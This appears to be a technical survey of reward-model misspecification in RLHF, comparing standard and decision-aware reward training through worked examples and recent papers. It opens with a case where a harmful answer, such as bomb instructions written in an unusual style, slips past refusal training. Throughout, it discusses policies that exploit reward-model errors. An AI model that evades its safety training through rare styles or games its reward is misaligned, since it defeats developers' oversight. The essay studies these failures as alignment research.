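Fluri's example is a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. It could give the explanation in many languages and styles, such as replacing every space with a cat emoji. Even if the developers penalize harmful answers in common styles, the reward model may overrate a harmful answer in a rare style.

These are worst-case results. A data distribution counts as unsafe if any reward model with a low error fails, even one that training is unlikely to produce. A neural network that has learned to penalize bomb instructions in English may well penalize them in other styles too. Fluri acknowledges that deep learning often does better than its worst case, and leaves open how much these failures contribute to the problems seen in practice.

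### What a KL penalty changes

We can add RLHF's usual KL penalty to the example, with a reference model that generates each of the three answers as often as it occurs in the data.

| Policy | A | B | C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.91 |
| Trained with β = 1 | 63% | 34% | 3% | 0.90 |
| Trained with β = 0.5 | 64% | 28% | 8% | 0.87 |
| Trained with β = 0.2 | 27% | 6% | 67% | 0.32 |

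A strong penalty limits the damage, but all three trained policies are worse than the reference model. With the correct reward and $\beta=0.2$, the average would rise to 0.96.

Fluri and colleagues proved that similar problems persist with a regularization penalty. If the reward model's error is small enough, the trained policy has less regret than the reference model, unless the reference model is already the best policy once the penalty is included. But for any fixed error and penalty, the data can still be unsafe, although the bad answers have to be rarer than without a penalty.

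An accurate reward model can give a bad policy because the policy depends exponentially on the score. For an answer with reference probability $p$ to become common, its score has to exceed the others by about $\beta\log(1/p)$. This adds about $p\,\beta\log(1/p)$ to the average error, an amount that goes to zero as $p$ does. With $\beta=0.2$, a worthless answer that the reference model writes once in a million times needs a score of only about 3.8 to become common, and this adds 0.000004 to the average error.

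### Poor coverage is different from misspecification

A reward model with low error can still give a policy with high regret, even when the reward class contains the true reward. Suppose the reward model has a separate score for each answer, and raters follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. If developers collect 100 comparisons of answers from the reference model, only about two will include answer C. There is a 10% chance that C appears at least once and wins every comparison it is in, and maximum likelihood then raises its score without limit.

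With 10,000 comparisons, about 200 involve C. The standard error of C's score is then about 0.16, so the reward model will almost certainly rank C last. More data of the same kind can therefore solve poor coverage, at least in principle. If the model is misspecified, more such data would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong parameter.

In practice the two problems occur together, since a misspecified model often has its largest errors on rare answers.

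### Which step each remedy changes

Researchers have tried to fix the mismatch at every stage of RLHF, but only one of these remedies comes close to IEO.

| Remedy | What it changes | Is it IEO? |
|---|---|---|
| Robust regret optimization | The optimization step | No |
| Doubly robust preference optimization | The whole criterion, which becomes the policy's estimated win rate | Nearly |
| Variance-reduced preference optimization | The estimation loss, but not its limit | No |
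| New comparisons of the current policy's answers | The data | No |
| Weighting the reward fit towards the policy | The estimation loss | Only partly |

### Guarding against the largest regret

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, keep the learned reward but treat it as uncertain. For each prompt, they consider all reward vectors $s$ whose total distance from the learned scores $\hat r$ is at most $\delta$. They then look for the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest:

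$$\min_\pi\ \max_{\sum_i|s_i-\hat r_i|\le\delta}\Bigl[\max_i s_i-\sum_i\pi_i s_i\Bigr].$$

For a given policy, the largest regret is

$$\delta+\max_i(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i)-\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i.$$

The worst case occurs when the whole error $\delta$ falls on one answer that has a high score but that the policy rarely writes. The best policy therefore spreads its probability over several high-scoring answers. Each answer other than the top one gets probability $(\hat r_i-t)/\delta$ if its score $\hat r_i$ is above a threshold $t$, and zero otherwise. The top answer gets the remaining probability. As $\delta$ grows, the policy moves from always writing the top answer to writing all answers equally often.

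Ordinary robust optimization maximizes the worst-case reward. Wang and colleagues proved that minimizing the worst-case regret instead gives at least as high a true reward if the learned reward ranks all answers correctly.

That condition fails for the overrated answer C. With $\delta=3$, the regret method writes C 58% of the time and has an average true reward of 0.39. The worst-case method writes all three answers equally often and gets 0.60. Both are far below the reference model's 0.91. Both methods ignore that C is rare in the data, which is the best reason to distrust its score.

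The paper's regret bound does depend on coverage. It equals twice the average reward error times a factor that compares how much the policies differ on each answer with that answer's share of the data. For C this factor can reach 100, so an error of 0.02 gives a bound of 4, although regret cannot exceed 1 here.

To apply the method to a language model, Wang and colleagues modify group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The algorithm has four steps:

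1. Sample a group of answers from the current policy and score them with the reward model.
2. Set $\delta$ according to how far the policy has moved from its starting point.
3. Add a bonus to each score, which is larger for answers with a high score and a low probability.
4. Update the policy as in ordinary GRPO.

They tested it on a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, using a larger reward model to measure quality. The two reward models agreed on 85.7% of pairs. The table shows the highest reward each method reached under the larger reward model, as an improvement over the initial policy and averaged over five runs. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is an older standard algorithm.

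| Method | Highest reward by the standard | Learned reward at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Robust regret, smoothed bonus and changing δ | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Robust regret, bonus for one answer only | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 |

The simpler version did worse than GRPO, so the gain depended on the details of the method. Wang and colleagues also used the larger reward model to set the initial $\delta$ and tune other settings, and developers may not have such a standard to tune against. The training losses contained no KL penalty, so the comparison does not show how much the method would add to ordinary RLHF.

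### Scoring policies by their win rate

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, judge each candidate policy by its win rate, which they estimate directly from the comparisons. The win rate is the probability that raters prefer an answer from the policy to one from the reference model.

Let $\hat g(y,y')$ be a preference model's estimate of the probability that raters prefer $y$ to $y'$. Let $Z=1$ if they chose $y_1$ and 0 if they chose $y_2$, and let $w(y)=\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. Each comparison contributes

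$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\bigl[\hat g(y,y_1)+\hat g(y,y_2)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl(w(y_1)-w(y_2)\bigr)\bigl(Z-\hat g(y_1,y_2)\bigr),$$

and the estimated win rate is the average over all comparisons. The first part trusts the preference model. The second corrects it by its errors on the actual comparisons, with more weight on answers that the policy writes more often than the reference model does.

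Under the faulty reward model, a policy that always writes C beats the reference model 74% of the time, but the true figure is 29%. The correction removes the whole error on average, but it relies on the 2% of comparisons that involve C, each with a weight of 100. With 1,000 comparisons, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.14.

The method is doubly robust because the estimate converges to the true win rate if either the preference model or the assumed reference model is correct. Xu and colleagues then choose the policy with the highest estimated win rate, minus a KL penalty. They proved that its win rate falls short of the best in the policy class by at most an amount of order

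$$\beta+\sqrt{\frac vn}+e_{\text{ref}}\,e_g,$$

where $v$ measures the complexity of the policy class, and $e_{\text{ref}}$ and $e_g$ are the errors in the reference model and the preference model. If the developers generated the answers with their own model, they know its probabilities and $e_{\text{ref}}=0$. With enough data and a small $\beta$, the method then approaches the best-in-class win rate even if the preference model is badly wrong. This is the main advantage of IEO, and the method is the closest to IEO among those discussed here.

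The guarantee requires the ratio $w$ to stay bounded. For long answers it can be very large, so in practice Xu and colleagues cap it, which leaves some of the preference model's error uncorrected. In the example, a cap of 10 would lower the estimated win rate of C only from 74% to 70%.

The win rate can also be the wrong target. In the earlier Pell Grant example, a policy that omits the grant wins most comparisons, so this method would choose it.

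When GPT-4o judged summaries of Reddit posts, the method won 57.5% to 98.5% of comparisons with seven variants of DPO. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, it beat PPO 57% of the time when both used the same Bradley–Terry preference model, and it did about as well as DPO. A version with a more general preference model did better.

### The same target with less noise

The method of Ye and colleagues, variance-reduced preference optimization, also uses a second preference model, but only to make the usual fit more precise. The second model is more flexible than the main one. Let $\bar\ell_\theta(y_1,y_2)$ be the loss that the main model would have on a pair, on average, if the second model's probabilities were correct. The new loss is

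$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\bigl[\ell_\theta(\text{comparison }i)-\bar\ell_\theta(\text{pair }i)\bigr]+\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\bigl[\bar\ell_\theta(y,y')\bigr].$$

Developers can estimate the last term as precisely as they like, without raters, by generating more answers from the reference model. If they know the reference model, the two added terms cancel on average.

This reduces noise only when the main model is wrong, because otherwise the best parameter doesn't depend on which pairs happen to be in the data. When it does depend on them, the extra generated pairs average out that variation.

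The new loss does not change the pseudo-true parameter. The earlier reward model, which could only multiply length by $\theta$, would still score the long answer highest, and would make this mistake more reliably. Ye and colleagues' regret formula gives the same limiting regret for both losses.

The formula also neglects the bias of the estimates, which is of order $1/n$. When the model is wrong, the expected reward usually has a nonzero slope at the pseudo-true parameter, so this bias changes the regret by order $1/n$, the same order as the effect of the variance. A lower variance then guarantees lower regret only under further conditions.

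The gains in experiments were still large. On Anthropic's data, a GPT judge preferred the new method's answers to DPO's 78% to 81% of the time. On a broader set of instructions, the method beat the initial model 94% of the time, compared with 84% for DPO and 91% for the best rival. The gain over DPO was smaller on Reddit summaries, where the assumed reference model differed from the one that produced the data.

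### New comparisons of the current policy's answers

Developers can also improve coverage by asking raters about the current policy's answers. After training with $\beta=0.2$, the example policy writes C 67% of the time. In a new batch of 100 pairs, about 44 instead of two would compare C with another answer, and raters would quickly expose the error.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the simplest form of online DPO, which in each round fits the next policy only to the newest batch of comparisons. As the policy gets closer to the best one, the comparisons become more informative about the answers that matter.

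Let $C$ be a coverage number that is large when the reference model rarely writes the kinds of answers that the best policy writes. To estimate the policy's parameters to within $\varepsilon$, the two approaches need a number of comparisons of order

$$\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ with fixed data},\qquad \max\Bigl\{\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\ C\log\frac R\varepsilon\Bigr\}\ \text{ with new data each round},$$

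where $R$ limits the size of the parameters. The second expression leaves out further logarithmic factors. With $C=1{,}000$, $R=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the expressions give 100,000 and about 3,900. Kim and colleagues describe the difference as exponential, but this applies only to the part that depends on coverage. For very small $\varepsilon$, both numbers grow like $1/\varepsilon^2$, and new data reduces the total by a factor of $C/R^2$, or 40 in this case.

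They also propose a version that needs only two rounds. Half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution designed to cover every feature, which removes the dependence on $C$.

Each round should keep the KL penalty relative to the original reference model. If the developer uses the previous round's policy instead, then for a fixed reward, $K$ rounds with penalty $\beta$ have the same effect as one round with penalty $\beta/K$. With enough rounds, the policy writes only the answer with the highest score.

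The theorems assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the policy class contains the best policy, so they show that new data solves a coverage problem, but not that it solves misspecification. With a restricted policy class, new comparisons can still leave the policy far from the best in the class, as Shi and colleagues found for online DPO. And if another AI system labels the comparisons, the policy converges to that system's preferences.

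### Weighting the reward fit towards the policy

New comparisons are expensive, so another option is to reweight the old ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses importance weighting, which gives a comparison more weight if the current policy is more likely than the original model to write the answers being compared. The reward model then fits best on the kinds of answers the current policy tends to write. Retraining the reward model after every policy update would take too much computation, so the method retrains it only occasionally.

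The paper shows that ordinary RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited data. Weighting addresses this by changing which errors count, but it still measures prediction error rather than the policy's value, so training may never settle on one policy. This could happen in the length example, where the medium answer is best and the short one worst, if the KL penalty is weak and the developer alternates between fully retraining the reward model and the policy.

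| Policy mostly writes | Pairs with the most weight | New θ | Next policy mostly writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | Medium and long | −1 | Short answers |
| Short answers | Short and medium | 2 | Long answers |

The cycle repeats indefinitely. IEO would choose a positive $\theta$ and stay with the long answer, the best that this reward class can produce.

The objective can also account for the dependence on the policy. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a two-level problem in which the goal is to find the reward with the lowest prediction loss on answers from the policy that reward produces. For pairs, this is the same as minimizing the DPO loss on the policy's own answers. The gradient has one term that improves predictions and another that changes which answers the policy writes.

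The second term can pull the policy away from the best policy even if the reward model is correct. In the earlier example with two answers, the best policy writes A 88% of the time, but this objective is lowest when the policy writes A 76% of the time. A more even mix produces fewer pairs of identical answers, and nobody can predict which of two identical answers a rater will choose. Minimizing the objective therefore sacrifices some reward to make raters' choices more predictable.

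In *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) give theoretical support for weighting towards high rewards. They study a two-layer network that learns a reward from noisy numerical scores. The true reward depends on only one hidden direction in the input, $r^*(x)=\sigma^*(\langle\theta^*,x\rangle)$, and the inputs are normally distributed. They weight each observation by $e^{y/\beta}$, where $y$ is its score, to imitate how a KL-penalized policy favors high rewards.

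They first show that this weighting can help the network find the hidden direction. Consider a reward of $-(u^4-6u^2+3)$, where $u$ is the position along that direction. Its linear, quadratic and cubic components are zero, so simple correlation with the unweighted scores needs on the order of $d^3$ samples with $d$ features. Exponential weighting gives the scores a quadratic component, which reduces the number of samples to order $d$, apart from logarithmic factors. The temperature $\beta$ must stay above a fixed threshold, or a few misleading high scores dominate.

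However, this benefit comes from transforming the scores nonlinearly. For this reward, squaring them would also reveal a quadratic component, without favoring the answers the policy will write. The result is therefore weak evidence for matching the weights to the policy.

Their other main results bound the loss in policy value when the network fits its output layer with such weights. These bounds confirm that errors matter most where the policy concentrates, but they also show that weighting can require much more data as $\beta$ falls. If the true reward has a quadratic peak and the coverage factor stays the same, halving $\beta$ multiplies the sampling term by about 2.6, which takes 45 times as much data to offset. If the weights come from an imperfect learned reward instead of the observed scores, the bound has an extra factor that can grow quickly as $\beta$ falls.

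Higuchi and colleagues do not compare these bounds with a bound for an unweighted fit. Their network can approximate the true reward increasingly well as it grows, so the analysis also does not cover a reward class with a fixed approximation error, where the case for weighting would be strongest.

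## Does inevitable misspecification favour decision-aware reward training?

Reward models never match human values exactly, and IEO does better than ETO when the model is wrong and data are plentiful. It is tempting to conclude that developers should train reward models for the policies they lead to, rather than for accurate predictions of raters' choices. That argument needs five premises:

1. Reward models are misspecified.
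2. When a model is misspecified, IEO's limiting regret is no higher than ETO's.
3. The model's error is large relative to the sampling noise.
4. Developers can measure the cost of a decision on data.
5. The decision problem in training is the same as the one in use.

The argument breaks down mainly at premise 4, because the cost of a policy's answers is exactly what developers don't know.

### Misspecification and noise

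Premise 1 is almost certainly true, but it covers several kinds of error: the reward class can be too small, the assumed model of raters' choices can be wrong, and raters can misjudge answers. An integrated method that learns from the same raters can't correct their misjudgements, however certain these are to occur.

Premise 2 is true by definition, since IEO picks the member of the class with the lowest true cost. It helps only someone who can find out that cost, so its usefulness depends on premise 4.

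Whether premise 3 holds depends on the problem. In the newsvendor example with a true standard deviation of 1.1, IEO overtook ETO at about 140 days of data. Each day showed what any order would have cost. If IEO could use only one day in ten while ETO still used them all, the crossover would move to about 2,100 days. Reward learning resembles the second case. A developer with 100,000 comparisons may have only a handful that involve the unusual answers a trained policy writes, and only those help much in judging that policy.

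### The missing cost function

Let $\pi_\phi$ be the policy that results from training on the reward model $r_\phi$, and let $v(x,y)$ again be how much people value answer $y$ to prompt $x$ when they understand it fully. Leaving out the KL penalty, IEO for reward models would be

$$\hat\phi^{\text{IEO}}=\arg\max_\phi\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\phi}\bigl[v(x_i,y)\bigr].$$

The newsvendor can evaluate the corresponding formula on past demand, but a developer can't evaluate this one without knowing $v$. A developer who knew $v$ could train the policy on it directly and wouldn't need a reward model.

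The developer therefore has to replace the true average value of a policy, $V(\pi)$, with a measured value $\tilde V(\pi)$. Suppose the two differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every policy, and let $\pi^*$ be the best policy that any reward model in the class produces. IEO picks the policy with the highest measured value, so

$$V(\hat\pi^{\text{IEO}})\ \ge\ \tilde V(\hat\pi^{\text{IEO}})-\varepsilon\ \ge\ \tilde V(\pi^*)-\varepsilon\ \ge\ V(\pi^*)-2\varepsilon.$$

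With perfect measurement, IEO's limiting regret is lower than ETO's by $\delta$. With imperfect measurement, IEO is guaranteed to keep an advantage only if $\delta>2\varepsilon$. Showing that reward models are wrong establishes at most that $\delta$ is positive, and gives no information about $\varepsilon$.

There are several ways to measure a policy's value.

| What scores the policy | What the developer has to assume |
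|---|---|
| New human judgements of its answers | Raters judge well, and there is money to repeat this for every reward model tried |
| Old comparisons, weighted towards its answers | Raters judge well, and the data contain the kinds of answers it writes |
| Another fitted model | That model is accurate on the policy's answers |
| Old comparisons combined with another fitted model | Raters judge well, and either the weights or the model is right |

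New judgements come closest to what the theorems assume, but a great many are needed. Estimating one policy's win rate with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,500 comparisons, so testing 1,000 reward models this way would take 2.5 million. Wang and colleagues point out that policy training samples far too many answers for people to judge during training. Comparisons also measure win rate, which can rank policies differently from average value, as in the Pell Grant example.

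If a developer has a second fitted model $g$ that is accurate enough to score policies, the obvious step is to train the policy on $g$, which is ETO with a better reward model. In shipping or stocking, a company may want a simple model for daily decisions and use a complicated one only to train it. In RLHF, the reward model is usually not needed after training, so there is less reason to keep it simple. A small reward model may still take less compute to run, and considering only the policies it produces may prevent the policy from exploiting some errors in $g$.

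### When only the chosen decision's cost is visible

Between the newsvendor and the developer is the driver who records only the total time of each trip. In their 2024 paper on this case, Hu and colleagues keep the IEO objective but replace the unobserved street times with a score calculated from the trip. Let $w$ be the route taken, $C$ its total time, $\hat f(x)$ a fitted model of the street times, and $\hat\Sigma(x)$ an estimate of $\mathbb{E}[ww^\top\mid x]$, which records how often past drivers used each street and each pair of streets. The three possible scores are

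$$\hat f(x),\qquad \hat\Sigma(x)^{-1}w\,C,\qquad \hat f(x)+\hat\Sigma(x)^{-1}w\,\bigl(C-w^\top\hat f(x)\bigr).$$

When $\hat\Sigma$ has no inverse, a pseudo-inverse takes its place. The direct score $\hat f(x)$ relies entirely on the fitted model. The middle, weighted score uses only observed totals. The last score combines the two and is doubly robust.

Suppose there are two routes with no streets in common, and past drivers took the highway on a quarter of days. The highway takes 20 minutes, but the fitted model predicts 18. The direct score is always 18. The weighted score is 80 on highway days and 0 on other days, which averages 20 but varies widely. The doubly robust score is 26 on highway days and 18 on other days, which also averages 20 but varies much less.

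These scores require two conditions. Past choices must not depend on anything unrecorded that also affects travel times, such as a radio warning about an accident. Past routes must also vary enough to reveal the travel time of every route the new policy might choose. A developer who generated the answers for comparison can satisfy the first condition by design. The second is much harder to meet in practice, because the reference model almost never writes some of the answers that a trained policy may write.

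If the root-mean-square errors of both fitted quantities are at most $\chi$, the direct and weighted scores add regret of order $\chi$, while the doubly robust score adds only order $\chi^2$. These additions vanish only if the errors do. The errors did not vanish in the earlier route experiment, where the model lacked two terms. The table shows regret after 1,600 trips, as a percentage of the best achievable cost, when the model lacks four terms of the true cost. SPO+ uses the direct score here.

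| Model behind the policy | Model of the missing costs | ETO | SPO+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | 10.39% | 2.06% |
| Correct | Wrong | 0.35% | 9.68% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10.39% | 9.69% |

SPO+ removes four fifths of ETO's regret in the first row, but almost none in the last. When the cost model is wrong, it hardly matters whether the policy model is correct. The best doubly robust version lowered the 9.68% only to 8.70%, even though past drivers had chosen routes at random, which makes the weights easy to estimate. Hu and colleagues found that the correction can add a lot of noise.

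The driver also has two advantages over the developer. First, a trip's duration is the quantity the driver wants to minimize, whereas a rater's choice is only evidence about an answer's value. Second, routes share streets, so a trip on one route gives information about many others. When Hu and colleagues treated each of the 70 routes as a separate option, the regret of SPO+ with correct models rose from 0.16% to 5.08%. Answers to a prompt have no known structure of this kind, so a developer has to generalize from one answer to another with a fitted model, which may itself be misspecified.

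*Decision-Focused On-Policy Learning for Contextual Linear Optimization with Partial Feedback* (Benslimane, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that makes decisions repeatedly and sees only what each one cost. The method can update the policy from the observed costs, which is unbiased but noisy, or from a fitted cost model, which is less noisy but may be biased. The paper tests both kinds of update and a mixture on four problems, including route choice and energy scheduling. Updating from observed costs alone did worst on all four, with 1.2 to 4.2 times the total regret of the mixture. Updating from the fitted model alone came close to the mixture on all four and beat it on energy scheduling.

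This success may not carry over to reward models. The theory of Benslimane and colleagues assumes that the class of cost models contains the true one, so the best-fitting model is the same whichever policy collects the data. With a misspecified reward model, the best fit can change whenever the policy changes, as in the earlier example where the policy alternated between long and short answers.

### Three policies and a reward model that sees only length

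A small example shows what IEO can and can't correct. Suppose people value an answer at twice its accuracy minus its length. The reward model uses only length, scoring each answer at $\theta$ times its length. The developers choose the highest-scoring of three candidate policies, each of which always writes one type of answer.

| Policy | Length | Accuracy | Value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
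| Brief | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Balanced | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Padded | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

A positive $\theta$ selects Padded and a negative $\theta$ selects Brief. We exclude $\theta=0$, where all three policies tie, so no reward model in this class selects Balanced.

The training data are comparisons of answers from a reference model. In every pair, one answer is longer by 1. In 80% of pairs the longer answer is also more accurate by 1, so people value it more by 1. In the other 20% the two are equally accurate, so people value the longer one less by 1. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, they choose the longer answer

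$$0.8\times0.731+0.2\times0.269=64\%$$

of the time. Maximum likelihood with unlimited data gives $\theta=\log(0.64/0.36)\approx0.57$, so ETO selects Padded, the worst policy. Collecting more of the same data makes this mistake more reliable. With five comparisons, ETO selects Brief by luck about a quarter of the time, and with 100 it almost never does.

IEO compares the policies' values and chooses a negative $\theta$ because Brief is better than Padded. That reward model predicts that raters prefer shorter answers, which is wrong for most pairs in the data, but it reduces the regret from 2 to 1.

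To make this choice, the developers have to find out that Brief is better than Padded. They could ask raters to compare answers from the two policies. Raters would choose Brief 73% of the time, and after 25 comparisons the chance that most favored Padded would be below 1%. But if raters also judged Balanced, the developers could pick Balanced and ignore the reward model. This would be SAA, which here beats both IEO and ETO. SAA is practical with three candidates but not with every policy a language model could learn.

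Now suppose raters are impressed by length, so each extra unit adds 1.5 to their judgement of an answer. They act as if Brief were worth 4.5, Balanced 7 and Padded 8. The table shows what each method selects when it has plenty of data, and the resulting regret, measured in true value.

| Method | Accurate raters | Biased raters |
|---|---|---|
| ETO, reward model sees length | Padded, 2 | Padded, 2 |
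| IEO, reward model sees length, raters score the policies | Brief, 1 | Padded, 2 |
| ETO, reward model sees length and accuracy | Balanced, 0 | Padded, 2 |

With biased raters, every method selects the worst policy, and new judgements of the policies' answers confirm the choice. A much smaller bias would be enough to make IEO choose wrongly. Padded is 3 units longer than Brief and worth 1 less, so IEO switches from Brief to Padded once the bias exceeds 1/3 per unit of length. The condition $\delta>2\varepsilon$ gives the same limit. The reward model that uses both features switches from Balanced to Padded only when the bias exceeds 1 per unit of length, because Balanced is better than Padded by a larger margin than Brief is, and is closer to Padded in length.

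### Larger reward models and limited data

This example supports an obvious objection to decision-aware reward training. IEO helped because the reward model could not represent accuracy, but adding accuracy to an ordinary reward model helped more, and large networks can already represent many features. The bias remained after both changes, and an integrated method scored by the same raters cannot detect it.

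The objection does not apply when the model of how raters choose is wrong. In Xing's example of limited attention, the fitted reward model ranks answer B above the better answer A, however large the network is. Directly comparing a policy that writes A with one that writes B would show which policy is better.

The best reply to the objection is that even a large network has limited capacity and limited data for the answers that policies come to write. Training should therefore focus on fitting those answers rather than ones the policy will never give. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) applies this idea by continually adapting the reward model to the current policy's answers. In its experiments, policies trained faster and generalized better than with a fixed reward model.

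*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* makes the case more explicitly. Its importance-weighting method assumes that the true human reward generally lies outside the reward class. In a summarization test with a one-billion-parameter model, a larger reward model stood in for the raters. Ordinary RLHF beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time, and the corrected method beat them 73.6% of the time after three rounds.

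However, the weights probably explain little of that gain. To reduce noise, the researchers raised each weight to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of 1,000 into 1.007. They also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest policy in each round, instead of from the original one. In a separate test with one run per method, ordinary RLHF won 59.6% of comparisons, and changing only the penalty raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two rounds and 71.7% with three. Tuning the strength of the original penalty did not match the full method, so refitting may still have helped somewhat.

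Collecting new comparisons is a more direct way to act on the reply. In the example with accurate raters, suppose the developers first select Padded and then ask raters to compare its answers with those of the other two policies. Raters choose Padded over Balanced 12% of the time and over Brief 27% of the time. Maximum likelihood on these comparisons gives a negative $\theta$, so the developers switch to Brief. If raters then compare Brief with the other two equally often, $\theta$ stays negative and the developers keep Brief. Ordinary fitting on the right data therefore reaches the same policy as IEO. This will not always work, since the earlier length example cycled forever, but it shows that when a reward model has limited capacity, choosing the data carefully is worth trying before changing the training criterion.

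### Reward models that serve more than one purpose

IEO tailors a model to one decision problem, which stays the same under premise 5. For a reward model, the problem includes the prompts, the policies that training can reach and any penalties the developers add. Theoretical work often holds these fixed. For instance, Wang and colleagues use the same distribution of prompts for training and deployment.

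In practice, developers sometimes reuse a reward model that others have trained. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for the later stages of training a language model, trains its policy on 75,815 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, scores the answers with an openly available reward model, and adds a penalty for length. It checks progress on prompts from a different collection. The reward model's developers could not have tailored it to this policy, these prompts and this penalty. A reward model that predicts judgements well over a wide range of answers is easier to reuse.

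Suppose the developers in the three-policy example keep IEO's reward model, which favors short answers, and later add a fourth candidate that writes nothing and so has a length, accuracy and value of 0. IEO's reward model then selects this candidate, and regret rises from 1 to 4. ETO's reward model still selects Padded, with a regret of 2. IEO's reward model was useful only because the original candidates included nothing shorter than Brief.

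A developer who trains the reward model and the policy together for one product can come closer to satisfying premise 5. Even then, users may ask for things that the training prompts did not cover.

### Experiments on integrated reward training

Several methods do adjust the reward model based on the policy it produces. In *PARL*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) describe RLHF as a two-level problem of the kind discussed earlier. The upper level adjusts the reward, accounting for how this would change the policy trained at the lower level. In simulated robot tasks, their method needed up to 63% fewer samples than existing methods.

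In its general form, this framework allows any measure of policy quality at the upper level, so it could express IEO. For RLHF, though, Chakraborty and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry likelihood of new comparisons between the policy's outputs. This likelihood can favor a worse policy even when the reward model is correct, as in the earlier example with two answers. Two later papers on simulated control tasks also score the reward by how well it predicts comparisons. *On The Sample Complexity Bounds In Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports better results on two benchmarks than PEBBLE, an earlier method that alternates between updating the reward and the policy. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) tests the approach on a simulated walker and a simulated running cheetah.

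The closest comparison for language models is in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). They trained a model to write happy tweets, with a rule-based sentiment score in place of human raters. The reward model and the policy had only four layers each. The two-level method produced clearly happier tweets than standard RLHF, and also did better than a method that alternated between updating the reward model and the policy.

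In this test, standard RLHF learned its reward only from the starting model's tweets, while the two-level method kept getting comparisons of new tweets, so some of its lead may come from better data. The alternating method also got new comparisons and still did worse than the two-level method, which is better evidence that accounting for the reward's effect on the policy helps. But the upper-level objective was again the Bradley–Terry likelihood, and the simulated rater was correct by definition, so the test could not show what happens when raters are biased.

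The theoretical guarantee is also weak. Zeng and colleagues proved that their algorithm approaches a reward where small changes no longer improve the upper-level objective, but this need not be the best reward. Under their bound, halving the remaining squared slope can take about 1,000 times as many samples, or 8 times as many if the policy's objective keeps a fixed bonus for varied behavior.

No one seems to have published an experiment that trains the same misspecified reward model twice on the same human comparisons, once to maximize likelihood and once to maximize the measured value of the resulting policy, and then checks both policies against an independent standard.
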